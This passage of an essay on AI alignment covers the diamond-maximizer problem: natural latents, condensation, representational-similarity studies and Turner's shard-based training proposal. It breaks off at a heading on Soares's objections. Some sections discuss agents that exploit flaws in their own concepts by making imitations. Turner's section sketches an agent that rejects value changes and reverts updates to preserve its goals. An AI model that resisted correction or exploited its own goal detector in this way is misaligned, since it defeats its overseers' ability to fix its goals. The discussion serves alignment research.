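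The bond count is harder to carry over. Someone who examines a piece from the middle of a stone can't tell how large the stone is, and so can't tell how many atoms qualify. It helps to compare the stone at different times instead of comparing different places in it. At noon and at one o'clock the stone has the same size and lattice, but the details of its vibrations are unrelated. More generally, according to Wentworth and Lorell, if one component of a system almost certainly stays fixed over some period while the rest gets thoroughly mixed, the fixed component is an approximate natural latent between the initial and final states. An engineer therefore has to choose which parts of the world to compare before asking whether a concept is natural.

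Even with a good choice of parts, the lattice latent describes only one stone, while the category "diamond" also includes undiscovered stones. In Wentworth's 2024 account, a category such as "dog" is a latent across many dogs. By analogy, the general properties of diamond would be a latent across many stones. Someone who studies one stone closely can predict how the others will bend light and scatter X-rays, even though their sizes and flaws vary independently.

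The agent also has to recognise that this stone's lattice is an instance of the general kind. Colour raises the same problem. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) asks what makes the redness of a marker the same as the redness of a car, when each could be a natural latent over the parts of its own object. This prompted the post's theorem, which relates latents over a mixture of distributions to latents over its component distributions, but the post does not explain how the theorem might answer the question. A commenter on *The Plan* complained that the theory does not distinguish particular objects from categories, which students of formal semantics learn to do at the start.

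### What the theorem gives a goal designer

Let Alice be the diamond maximizer before an ontology shift and Bob the same agent afterwards. If the theorem's conditions hold, Bob's model already contains the information needed to identify the lattice type, however the model works internally. De Blanc's procedure could search for a translation but could not guarantee that a good one existed. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could similarly use natural latents to check whether their concepts are likely to carry over to theories not yet developed.

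The agreement condition limits this guarantee, because scientists usually adopt a new theory for predictions that differ from the old one's. For example, classical physics implies that all solid elements need about the same amount of heat per atom to warm by one degree. At room temperature diamond needs only about a quarter of that, and in 1907 Einstein used quantum theory to explain why. The classical and quantum models therefore disagree about how the atoms in a diamond vibrate. If X₁ and X₂ record the exact position of every atom, the two models assign them different probabilities, and the theorem does not apply. The models agree much more closely if X₁ and X₂ record only average positions. Engineers who rely on the guarantee therefore have to guess in advance which parts of the old theory are right.

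Both models must also describe X₁ and X₂ in the same terms. Percepts would meet this requirement, since an agent keeps its camera when its model of physics changes, but they lead back to the sensor goal. Redundancy makes the latent a function of X₁ alone, so if X₁ is a camera image, the "diamond" that carries over is a function of the image, and a photograph of a diamond will satisfy it. To get a structure goal, the engineers have to apply the conditions to pieces of crystal, which they must already be able to identify in the new model. They therefore have to solve part of the translation problem before the theorem can help with the rest.

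By the theorem, a function from Λᴮ to Λᴬ exists, and the proof suggests how to compute it. The engineers could take a value of Bob's latent, have Bob's model generate an example of X₁ that fits it, and run their old lattice test on the example. If the conditions hold exactly, every example gives the same answer. But the engineers would have to find Λᴮ inside the new model and get the model to fill in atomic detail from a summary, and *The Plan* lists efficient sampling of low-level detail among the unsolved problems. The theorem also doesn't limit the computing time. Bob's latent could be an encrypted copy of X₁, which determines the lattice type as a plain copy would but is useless to anyone without the key. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

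*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* notes that "approximately determined" means only that little entropy remains, which may not imply that some function gives the right answer with high probability. It does imply this for a concept with a fixed list of possible values. If ε bits of uncertainty remain, the best guess is wrong at most ε/2 of the time, or at most 6 percent for Carol's 0.12 bits. But this limits only the average error over the situations the model expects, and the error rate may be higher in the situations an optimizer chooses.

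Carol's average uncertainty is 0.058 bits because most coins in her example have a clear bias. If she could choose a perfectly fair coin, her uncertainty about the first batch's winner would rise to almost one bit, about seventeen times the average. A diamond maximizer can likewise choose which stones to make. Suppose its new model cannot distinguish diamond from an exotic imitation, and it expects one stone in a billion to be the imitation. This adds only about thirty billionths of a bit to the error. But if the process that yields the imitation takes fewer resources, the agent will use that process for every stone.

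The agent can also undermine redundancy directly. A piece from one end of a mined stone is good evidence of what the other end is made of, but an agent could grow a thin layer of diamond around a core of graphite. Engineers could recalculate the errors for the situations that the agent's plans would produce, but they would have to do so for every plan, including those they had not imagined. The average-case guarantee is therefore more reassuring for an agent that only describes diamonds than for one that makes them.

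### Models that almost agree

Wentworth and Lorell's bound still applies when mediation and redundancy hold only approximately. But their earlier post *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that it can fail completely when the models' predictions differ slightly.

In the counterexample, X₁ is a message of one million random bits, and X₂ is the output when it is sent through a channel. If the channel works, X₂ is an exact copy of X₁, and the natural latent is the whole message. If the channel is broken, X₂ is unrelated random bits, so the natural latent is empty. The first agent assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, to the channel being broken. The second agent assigns that probability to the channel working.

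The two agents' predictions differ by only about 50 bits of Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure de Blanc also used. The full message is natural for the first agent and the empty latent is natural for the second, each with an error of about a billionth of a bit. Yet the full message contains a million bits of information about X₁, while the empty latent contains none. With longer messages and smaller probabilities, the errors can be made arbitrarily small while the gap between the latents grows exponentially relative to the gap between the predictions.

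Fifty bits is small compared with a million, but a difference of that size means each agent is almost certain that the other is wrong. A commenter on the post thought that their concepts *should* differ, since a short experimental paper can decide between two theories of the brain and may lead its readers to reorganise everything they know about the subject. The commenter also doubted that a sensible agent would blend the two cases into one latent, and thought it would more likely keep a separate set of concepts for each hypothesis and try to find out which was true. *Minimal motivation of natural latents* (2024) treats tiny mixtures as the main remaining loophole in the argument and points out that agents could in principle settle such differences by experiment. In the example, a single test message would be enough. However, a diamond maximizer in the middle of an ontology shift may be in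 this position, since a few decisive measurements can turn one model into the other, and its goal has to survive the change.

Wentworth and Lorell considered measuring the distance between predictions differently, adding further requirements for natural latents, or judging both agents' latents against one true distribution. They also partly repaired the channel example by building the latent through *resampling*, which means redrawing each variable at random from the values that the others make likely. The first agent's resampled latent nearly always contains the message, while the second agent's nearly always contains noise. The two latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal, but the agents now agree, to within about 100 bits, on what any given value of the latent would imply about X₁ and X₂.

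At first they did not know whether this would work beyond the one example. About a month later they added a proof of a bound of this kind for any two distributions. They called the bound "mediocre" because it grows with the number of variables, and they expected someone could improve it. It also guarantees a goal designer less than the original theorem does, since two agents can agree on what a value of the latent would mean and still disagree about whether that value ever occurs.

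A separate gap was that the 2025 theorem requires the latent to be exactly computable from X₁, and a resampled latent isn't, because it contains randomness. Wentworth and Lorell's older, *stochastic* definition of natural latents permits noise. It requires only that someone who has seen one part can learn almost nothing more about the latent from the other. In August 2025 they announced a proof that wherever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, an approximate deterministic one exists too. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found a flaw in the proof.

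The new proof in Lorell's *Redux* (2026) shows that the deterministic latent's total error is at most 1,771 times the stochastic latent's. Lorell developed the proof with large language models over about a month and checked it with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. Commenters soon reduced the factor to 96, and Lorell's tests suggest that the true value is near 2. If the stochastic error is a thousandth of a bit, a factor of 1,771 guarantees only that the deterministic error is below 1.8 bits, while a factor of 96 guarantees that it is below about 0.1 bits. The proof does not solve the tiny-mixtures problem, because it concerns two kinds of latent under a single set of predictions.

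### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that all the parts reveal, but a stone made of several crystals has structure at more than one level. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* deals with such cases by allowing many latents at once. *Elementary condensation* (2026) summarises the theory as claiming, roughly, that there is a right answer to what concepts are in a body of data, and that any two agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on it.

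The theory sorts latents by which observed variables they help to explain. Each group of these variables can have one latent that contributes to every variable in the group and to no others. *Condensation and relevance* (2026) compares this to a library's card catalogue, which lists the books to fetch for a particular purpose. In an ideal library, a reader with a question about any group of variables could fetch only the relevant books and find nothing superfluous in them.

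Eisenstat's *conditioned score* makes this precise. For a group A of observed variables, the score is the total information in all the latents that contribute to any member of A, counting shared information once. This total is always at least H(X_A), the information in the variables themselves. A *perfect condensation* reaches this minimum for every group at once.

*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) illustrates the score with 36 points on a plane. The points form four clusters, which form two groups with nearby centres. One model predicts each point from all the earlier ones. It scores perfectly on a set of the first few points, but badly on a later point alone, because that point depends on all the earlier ones. A second model generates all the points from one long random vector and scores well only on the full set. A third model has separate latents for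 the cluster centres, the group centres and the clusters' common shape, and it comes close to the minimum score for most sets of points. It cannot quite reach the minimum because one point does not determine the exact centre of its cluster.

The main result concerns two perfect condensations of the same variables. For any group of variables, each model has a bundle made up of the latent that contributes to exactly that group and every latent that contributes to a larger group containing it. Each model's bundle is a function of the other's. Perfection requires redundancy, in that each latent must be computable from any single variable it contributes to. Eisenstat also proved a version for imperfect scores, where information may spread into neighbouring latents, so one agent may need a somewhat larger bundle to recover what the other keeps in a smaller one.

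Natural latents are a special case of condensation. One can turn a natural latent into an approximate condensation with at most twice the error by using the latent for what all the variables share and keeping each variable's remaining details separate. Conversely, a good condensation gives a natural latent for any group of variables that has no further structure inside it. If the group does have such structure, the condensation gives only a weaker version, which one can recover from all the variables but one.

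The diamond with a grain boundary shows why the extra latents are useful. Given two pieces from each of its two crystals, the lattice type can be inferred from any piece, but each crystal's orientation can be inferred only from that crystal's pieces. A single natural latent for all four pieces therefore cannot include either orientation, and without the orientations it fails to mediate between the pieces. A condensation can have one latent for the lattice type and another for each orientation. With many stones, it could similarly separate what all diamonds have in common from what is particular to each, which is some progress on the relation between a lattice and the category "diamond".

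Condensation still requires the two agents to describe the same observed variables, and it has few worked examples. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat gives one in which the latent variables are the biases of several dice and the observations are repeated rolls. He writes that he would like better-developed examples so he can formulate stronger theorems.

### What the theory still lacks

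Wentworth's long-term plan is to understand abstraction well enough to read the concepts inside an AI, find one that would make a good goal, and redirect the AI's search for plans towards it. *The Plan* describes natural latents as a major foothold, but by 2025 he and Lorell were mainly working on finding the next one. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the whole field has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

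The theory specifies what information a good high-level description must contain, but not how to represent it. An engineer may know that the lattice type is in the model somewhere without knowing whether to look for a number, a list or a pattern spread over thousands of values. The theory also provides little information about high-level laws. It might identify temperature and volume as the variables that belong in a law about gases, but it does not supply the law. A diamond maximizer needs such laws to predict which furnace settings will produce diamond.

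Some readers of the plan doubted that this line of work is as far along as its authors believe. One commenter thought it tries to derive a general theory of concepts from too few examples, when minds use many different mechanisms to form concepts. Another argued that some concepts depend on the kind of mind that uses them, so love and humour may be natural for humans but much less so for an AI. That objection hardly applies to diamond, whose lattice is the same whoever looks at it, but it suggests that success with diamond would be weak evidence about other goals.

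The least developed part of the plan is how a trained network comes to represent the structure of its surroundings. The theorems describe ideal agents with explicit probabilities, but engineers have to inspect real networks to discover what concepts they use. Wentworth calls this area "wide open" and proposes training several kinds of network on images or video of real physical systems, then looking for regularities in what they represent and in what form.

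## Checking whether trained models share concepts

Each layer of a neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a list of atoms, into a long list of numbers called a *representation*. If separately trained networks represent diamond in similar ways, a goal defined using one network's representation of diamond is more likely to carry over to another network.

Researchers compare the representations in two networks by giving both networks the same inputs and looking at how each one arranges them, for example which inputs end up close together. Comparing the representations number by number is not useful, because the two lists of numbers may differ in length, and the fortieth number in one network may have nothing to do with the fortieth in the other.

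### Comparing neighbours

A common measure is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each input, one finds the k other inputs whose representations are closest to its own in each network, then calculates the fraction of these neighbours that the two networks share. The score is the average of this fraction over all inputs and runs from 0 to 1. Here is an invented example with six materials and k = 1.

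| Material | Nearest neighbour in network A | Nearest neighbour in network B | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Silicon | Graphite | No |
| Silicon | Diamond | Diamond | Yes |
| Graphite | Layered boron nitride | Layered boron nitride | Yes |
| Layered boron nitride | Graphite | Graphite | Yes |
| Table salt | Potassium chloride | Potassium chloride | Yes |
| Potassium chloride | Table salt | Table salt | Yes |

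The score is 5/6, or 0.83. Unrelated networks would average 0.2, since each material has five possible neighbours. But the score alone doesn't show that the one mismatch is diamond. Network A places it next to silicon, which has the same lattice, and network B places it next to graphite, which is also carbon.

A match on diamond would also be inconclusive. If both networks placed it next to silicon, they might both represent the lattice, or both might have learned that articles on semiconductors mention the two together. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that, for text, high similarity on intact inputs does not show whether networks merely respond to the same words or are sensitive to how the words combine. For example, "a diamond in a box" and "a box in a diamond" contain the same words but describe different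 arrangements.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that similarity scores do not establish what a representation is about. If two networks respond identically to diamonds and to good fakes, their scores will be high, but the concept they share may be "diamond or good fake".

Another widely used measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all pairs of inputs instead of only close ones. Let Kᵢⱼ be the similarity of inputs i and j in one network and Lᵢⱼ their similarity in the other, both adjusted to average zero. Then

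CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where the sums run over all pairs. CKA equals 1 if the two tables of similarities are proportional. Like the neighbour score, it gives one number for a whole set of inputs and can hide a disagreement about any one of them.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Much of the recent interest in these measures comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which compared vision models with language models by giving one a picture and the other its caption. As the models got larger, the distances between items in the vision models became more similar to those in the language models. Huh and colleagues proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they likened to Plato's ideal reality.

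*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways in which larger networks can score higher without having more in common. The first is through width, meaning how many numbers each representation contains. CKA is above zero even for unrelated networks, and it rises with the ratio of width to the number of inputs. The comparison used 1,024 pictures and captions, and the widest networks had about eight times as many numbers in each representation. The second is through depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances of a lucky match. Two 12-layer networks provide 144 pairs, and two 80-layer networks provide 6,400.

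Width affects the neighbour score much less. For unrelated networks, the score averages k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of inputs. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is about 1 percent.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, then recalculated the score many times, repeating the search for the best layers each time. If s is the real score and τ is a threshold that shuffled scores exceed at most 5 percent of the time, the calibrated score is

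max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0).

A real score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14, and a real score of 0.28 becomes zero.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before calibration, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86. Afterwards it was 0.45, which leaves room for a weak trend, but they saw no systematic increase with model size. For the neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The networks' representations increasingly matched in which items were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues named this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. According to EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), the MIT researchers behind the original hypothesis responded constructively.

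Later work suggests that the truth is somewhere between the two. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that, after calibration, agreement extends beyond close neighbours to the broad pattern of connections among all the items, but weakens as distances are required to match more exactly. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) arrange the criteria for agreement in a single hierarchy. They argue that the Platonic hypothesis is about agreement at the top of this hierarchy, while the evidence for it comes from neighbour overlap, which is near the bottom.

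A diamond maximizer can probably do without exact distances between concepts, because its utility function depends on which things are diamonds, not on how far diamond lies from a teapot. But the neighbourhoods have to be fine enough to separate diamond from lonsdaleite, and the evidence that networks agree at that level of detail is less encouraging. Among a thousand pictures, the ten nearest to a diamond ring might be assorted jewellery, but among a million they might all be diamond rings, so the networks have to agree on much finer distinctions. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that with about a million pictures, more capable language models showed a much weaker tendency to match vision models better.

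*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative. Even then, a vision model and a language model remain much less alike than two models of the same kind.

### Models of molecules and materials

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, by Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues at MIT (2025), is the study closest to the diamond case. It compares 59 models. Many take the positions of atoms and predict the energy of the arrangement and the forces on the atoms. Others learned from text strings that encode molecules, from protein sequences or structures, or from ordinary language. The researchers sampled 50,000 structures from each of several datasets and recorded each model's last hidden layer.

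The study used four measures. The main one, a version of CKA, counts only pairs of structures that are among each other's 25 nearest neighbours in both models. Distance correlation compares the distances between all the structures in one model with those in the other. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent quantities are needed to describe a model's representations. Information imbalance measures how well closeness in one model predicts closeness in another, and it can show that one model's representation contains the other's but not the reverse.

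On small molecules, models that read text strings resembled models that used atomic coordinates more closely than any vision model in the earlier work resembled a language model. The molecules were close to their lowest-energy shapes, so a list of bonds already contained most of the relevant information, which makes the similarity less surprising. Protein models that read sequences matched those that used structures almost twice as closely as the best pairs of text and coordinate models did for small molecules. Models with very different designs also had similar intrinsic dimensions, about 5 for the small molecules and about 10 for OMat24, a large collection of inorganic materials.

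On 1,000 materials from OMat24, the models that predicted energies more accurately also had representations closer to those of the best model, Meta's UMA Medium. Gröger and colleagues' objections apply less strongly here than to the picture captions, because materials models typically use a few hundred numbers per representation, far fewer than 50,000, and because the MIT team always compared the last layer instead of searching for the best match.

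One important exception was MACE-OFF, which predicted the energies of small molecules well but resembled the other accurate models only weakly. The researchers interpret it as a narrow solution that would transfer poorly, and a competing model did much better on a more varied benchmark. Still, the proposal to define diamond by its structure depends on any accurate observer recognising that structure, and MACE-OFF shows that accuracy on one range of molecules does not guarantee a shared representation.

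The results changed on structures unlike the training data. Most of the materials models had not been trained on anything like the large, complex molecules in the OMol25 dataset. They predicted those molecules' energies poorly, and nearly all of them collapsed onto similar representations that lacked important chemical information. By the global measures, the models were more alike on these molecules than on familiar materials, because they had all lost the same information. The neighbour-based measure fell, so it would have been a better warning of this loss. Similarity between the materials models depended mainly on training data for familiar structures and on architecture for unfamiliar ones. Edamadaka and colleagues concluded that models do not yet encode a truly universal structure.

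This matters for a diamond maximizer, which would look for faster ways to make diamond and might try arrangements of atoms that nobody has simulated. Its engineers would most want to compare two models' predictions in those cases, but the predictions might agree because both models lacked data on such arrangements.

The study also leaves the central question about diamond open. The researchers did not test any single concept, such as a carbon atom with four carbon neighbours, and they averaged over all the atoms in a structure, which would mix the representation of any one atom with those of the others. More fundamentally, the models that use coordinates receive every atom's element and position as input, and the text strings also specify the atoms. Like AIXI-atomic, these models work with atoms because people described the world to them that way. Their similarity is evidence that learners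 converge within one ontology, but it does not show that two learners starting from camera images would both discover carbon.

### Rebuilding one model's features from another's

In *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2025) compared how four models that predict energies and forces represent individual atoms, and found much less in common. They used the linear formula that best reconstructed one model's representation of each atom from another's. Their error measure is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and around 1 for a useless one.

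The average error was 0.66 with a single formula for all atoms and 0.37 with a separate formula for each neighbourhood of similar atoms. This measure is the square root of the unexplained share of the variation, so the single formula captured roughly half of the variation and the local ones about 85 percent. Chorna and colleagues expect large differences because the training target constrains the representation only weakly. In principle, a model could store the energy as one number in its representation and use the rest for unrelated details.

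The two studies are compatible because two models can represent the same structures as similar even if each stores many details that the other lacks. An engineer who wants to carry over the concept of diamond needs only that concept to be present in both.

Chorna and colleagues compared two versions of one model, one trained on a wide range of materials and the other only on organic molecules. On organic structures, the broader model's features reconstructed the narrower one's almost perfectly, with an error of 0.02, while the error in the other direction was 0.36. This is encouraging for rebinding a utility function after an agent adopts a richer model, which requires recovering the old concept from the new model, not the reverse. But both versions shared an architecture and took atoms as inputs, so this was a mild ontology shift at most.

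A direct test of whether models share the concept of diamond would use a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's representation of an atom whether the atom passes the second-neighbour test. Researchers could train the probe on one model, translate it to another with a linear formula, and try it on atoms from silicon, lonsdaleite, amorphous carbon and hot diamond. A good result would be more informative about the structural definition than any overall similarity score.

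### Sharing a representation but using it differently

Two networks might represent an input similarly and still do different things with it. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The models came from eight families and ranged from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The results below are averages over the 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models.

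| What Usama and Chang compared | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved | 0.897 |
| Problems that at least 10 of the 14 solved | 0.830 |
| Layers before a probe can tell whether the answer will be correct | 0.875 |
| Layers after that point | 0.274 |
| The trained models | 0.612 |
| The same models before any training | 0.864 |

The models were more alike on problems that most of them failed than on problems that most of them solved. Usama and Chang suggest that on a hard problem a model spreads its attention over the whole text instead of focusing on particular words, which leaves less room for models to differ. Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. They think this is because there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, but acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result. If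 they are right, one might hope that crystal structure is more like arithmetic than like common sense in this respect.

These CKA values may be inflated, because Gröger and colleagues found inflated scores in comparisons like this one, which uses only 800 problems and representations that can contain thousands of numbers. However, the neighbour score also rated the models more alike on hard problems (0.645 against 0.584) and more alike before training than after it (0.592 against 0.435). Much of the similarity evidently comes from giving the same text to networks of similar design, before they have learned anything about the world.

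The drop from 0.875 to 0.274 is the most relevant result for a goal designer. It suggests that the models took in the problems similarly but produced their answers differently. An engineer might therefore find the concept of diamond more easily in the parts of a network that describe the situation than in the parts that select an action.

Usama and Chang also argue that models share information about whether their answers are correct but hardly use it. A probe built on one model predicted another model's correctness 66 percent of the time, and deleting the information it relied on changed only 1.5 percent of answers, or 5.5 percent in a looser test. This evidence is weaker because always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9 percent of the time. Deleting information that barely improves on that guess should not change many answers.

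### Moving one concept from network to network

A more convincing demonstration would transfer a single concept from one network to another and check whether the second network behaved accordingly. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes such an experiment. At a chosen layer, each word in a language model's vocabulary has a vector, which is the change to the representation that would most increase the model's tendency to produce that word. The vectors of a text-only model and a vision-language model have much the same arrangement once one set is rotated to match the other. The researchers fitted this rotation using a subset of the words.

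The researchers then took a word's vector from the text-only model, rotated it and added it to the vision-language model's representation of one region of an image. This changed the vision-language model's description of that region only. A coincidence in similarity scores could not easily produce such a specific effect.

Usama and Chang cite a 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues, who used linear transformations to carry representations of concepts from one language model to another and alter the second model's behaviour. Edamadaka and colleagues cite 2025 work by Jha and colleagues, who translated text representations between very different models without any matched examples. De Blanc had to compare two complete models of a corridor to pair off their squares. Jha and colleagues' result suggests that something similar is possible for systems far too large for that method.

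All of this concerns human words, which are looser than a structural definition. The word "diamond" also refers to a suit of playing cards and a baseball infield. An engineer who moved the word's vector into a new model might get an agent that reliably recognised engagement rings but could not identify carbon atoms with four bonds.

### Why the concepts might agree

Wentworth expects different minds to share many concepts, because only some of the information about a physical system is useful for prediction. He says Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, expects an AI's concepts to become more alien as it becomes more capable. Most of the results above favour Wentworth's view so far, but other explanations fit them too.

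*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, posted in 2026, compares shared concepts to the similar bodies of sharks, dolphins and ichthyosaurs, which evolved separately but came to have nearly the same shape because they all needed to swim fast. That shape depends on having a backbone, and squid, which also hunt in the sea but have no backbone, look very different. The post argues that learners likewise converge when they face similar pressures in similar surroundings, but that the resulting concepts may depend on details of how the learners work, so learners that work differently might not share them.

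Its main evidence comes from image classifiers. A standard classifier labels ordinary photographs of apples as people do, but adding faint noise to one can make the classifier label it a toaster with high confidence. People also do not recognise the image that the classifier rates as most apple-like. Fort and colleagues, whose work the post describes, made classifiers give consistent answers for the same image at several resolutions, so fooling them took visible changes. To turn an elephant into a dinosaur, for example, the attack coloured it green and added spikes. The classifiers learned more human-like concepts only when their design included this requirement.

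For a diamond maximizer, this is the detector problem again. The agent and its engineers could agree on whether every stone in a museum is a diamond and still disagree on whether the stones it chose to make are diamonds.

One commenter complained that the post never clearly explains how a concept that belongs to the world differs from one that similar learners merely converge on. The commenter thought the relevant pressures on learners, to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently, are close to universal. This is a fair reply for simple physical concepts, and the post predicts that aliens living under the same physics would discover arithmetic, geometry and approximate objects. The disagreement matters more for goodness, and the commenter doubted that different kinds of agent would all come to represent it.

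Models may also converge mostly because people shaped their training data. Today's language and vision models learn from photographs, text and code that humans chose to produce, usually about things of roughly human size. Scientific data are no more neutral, because people built the instruments and decided what to measure. Materials models, for example, learn largely from simulations that physicists wrote using an existing theory of atoms and electrons. A defender of convergence can answer that adding more kinds of data should gradually remove the biases of each. But if physics is a patchwork of theories that work at different scales, more data might produce a patchwork of concepts too. Even thermodynamics, the favourite example of natural concepts, requires someone to choose which details of a gas to ignore.

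Experiments could help separate these explanations. Researchers could train one network on X-ray scattering and another on how samples conduct heat and sound, without giving either any information about atoms, and check whether both come to represent the lattice. If shared human data cause the convergence, it should weaken as the sources of data become less alike. Edamadaka and colleagues' results slightly support this explanation, since on familiar structures models resembled others with the same training data more than others with the same architecture. The proposed experiment would not remove all human influence, because people would have built both instruments.

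To test whether the concept is fragile, researchers could have one materials model design the structure that its own diamond probe rates highest, then check that structure with a second model and the second-neighbour test. If all three still agreed after a long search, the concept would look robust. If the structure was not diamond despite its high rating, the engineers would know not to use the probe as a goal. Repeating the search with different architectures would show whether the weakness was specific to one or common to all of them. As a related check, a commenter on the convergence post suggested training one learner on another's outputs to see whether the two generalise in the same way.

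Neither experiment would test the view that Wentworth attributes to Yudkowsky. Testing it would require comparing AI models with people as well as with one another, since two very capable AIs could share concepts that no human has. The clearest evidence for the view would be that the models grew steadily more alike while their concepts became less like ours.

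## Training an agent to want diamonds

An agent can have an excellent concept of diamond and still pursue something else. The methods described so far avoid this by having engineers write the utility function and connect it to the right part of the world-model. Developers of today's AI systems instead use *reinforcement learning*, in which a network tries out actions and an algorithm adjusts it to make the rewarded actions more likely. The developers choose the rewards, but the trained network's goal, if it has one, is whatever those adjustments produced.

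A network also tends to get its concepts and its habits of action from different stages of training. By learning to predict text, a language model learns that diamond is carbon in a cubic lattice, what glass imitations look like, and which stones impress people. All these concepts are needed for prediction, but none yet has any special influence on what the model does. If developers then reward it for finding diamonds, the rewards may strengthen any concept that was active at the time.

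A toy example shows how the wrong concept can win. Suppose a robot's tendency to approach an object is

v = w_d · x_d + w_s · x_s,

where x_d is how strongly the network registers a diamond lattice, x_s is how strongly it registers sparkle, and both weights, w_d and w_s, start at zero. Every object in training is a cut diamond with x_d = 1 and x_s = 2, because sparkle is easier to see. Each reward raises a weight in proportion to the strength of its feature, so w_s grows twice as fast as w_d, and sparkle contributes four times as much to v as the lattice does. Cut glass then scores 80 percent as high as a cut diamond, and a dull, rough diamond scores only 20 percent. The robot's record in training is perfect.

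### Turner's proposal

*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (Turner, 2022) describes how ordinary training might produce an agent that wants diamonds. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, presents this as a story, with many details he admits to making up, so that readers can see where it might fail. The agent must make a great many diamonds but may value other things too. Turner does not aim for a diamond maximizer, which he considers "extremely hard and anti-natural". The story is only about whether trainers can instil a value they have chosen, so the agent may even kill everyone.

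The training has three stages:

1. *Pretraining.* A large network learns to predict several kinds of data, with more material about diamonds than usual. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, this should give it a concept of diamond.
2. *Imitation.* The network learns to control a robot by copying people, first in simulations and then in the real world. Some of the recordings show people walking towards diamonds because they want them.
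3. *Reward.* The trainers reward the robot for going near diamonds. Its tasks get harder, from walking up to a diamond to winning simulated chess games and solving real mazes, and each one ends beside a diamond. The robot keeps its memory from task to task and goes on learning to predict what it will observe.

Turner expects the rewards to form *shards*, his term for influences on the agent's decisions that become active in particular situations. The earliest would be little more than a reflex to approach a nearby diamond. The network already has a concept of diamond, so a small adjustment should be enough to connect it to that action.

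The same adjustment could connect "shiny" or "gem" to the action instead of "diamond". To prevent this, Turner would sometimes replace the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs, a white shiny object or some other small object, and penalize the robot for approaching. In the toy example, penalties for approaching glass lower w_s, so w_d has to rise to compensate. He also suggests inspecting the network to find scenes that only its diamond concept can tell apart, and placing the written word "diamond" under the stone to activate the concept more strongly, though the word itself could become the goal, like "happy" in Armstrong's pictures of faces. All this has to happen early, before the robot knows enough about its training to behave well merely to avoid being changed.

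The plan doesn't specify what a diamond is. Turner thinks the agent will steer towards *prototypical* diamonds, so nobody has to settle how pure they must be or which arrangements of atoms count. Engineers therefore don't have to find carbon in the world-model, but whether lonsdaleite and disordered carbon count as diamond will depend on what the network learns. None of the decoys on his list would reveal this, because chairs and sapphires differ from diamond in much more than their bonds.

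Once the robot seeks diamonds, the trainers offer it bets. They penalize it for taking two diamonds for certain and reward it for taking a 50 percent chance of five, which is worth 2.5 on average. This should make it care about the expected number of diamonds.

Turner gives two reasons why the diamond shard should last. The first applies during training, while the world-model is still improving and may develop unfamiliar concepts that could replace "diamond" in guiding the robot's decisions. By the time such a concept appears, the robot already earns its rewards by acting on its diamond concept. Each new reward therefore strengthens the diamond concept's influence, and a rival concept could do little to increase the robot's reward.

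The other reason applies once the agent understands its own training. Any plan that would change its values away from diamonds leads to fewer diamonds, so an agent that judges plans by how many diamonds they lead to will reject it. The agent could try out updates on a copy of itself and go back to an earlier version if its values had drifted. Its shards would also sometimes conflict. For example, it might stop to look at a diamond nearby and miss a brief chance to acquire a hundred more elsewhere. Turner expects the shards to settle such conflicts in a "values handshake" and merge into one stable utility function, which would give most weight to diamonds and less to things such as power, games and human approval.

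The argument about training works only while the rewards continue and the old concept remains usable. If a better world-model splits "diamond" into cubic and hexagonal kinds, and every stone in training was cubic, the rewards are equally consistent with valuing only cubic diamonds and with valuing both kinds. Turner lists a catastrophic ontology shift among his open questions. His example is an agent that believes it is a robot and then discovers that it is a program running across a server farm. If it values being near diamonds, it is unclear what "near" now means. He expected further thought to resolve this question, but he gave no rule for translating the goal into the new world-model.

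He did answer the worry that the agent would look for something that falsely triggers its own diamond concept. Someone who values time with friends doesn't try to daydream so vividly that they believe their friends are there, because they judge that plan by their present values and can see that it includes no friends. An agent with a structure goal would reject the photograph in front of the lens for the same reason. But this only describes how such an agent would behave, and the trainers still have to produce one.

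### Soares's objections

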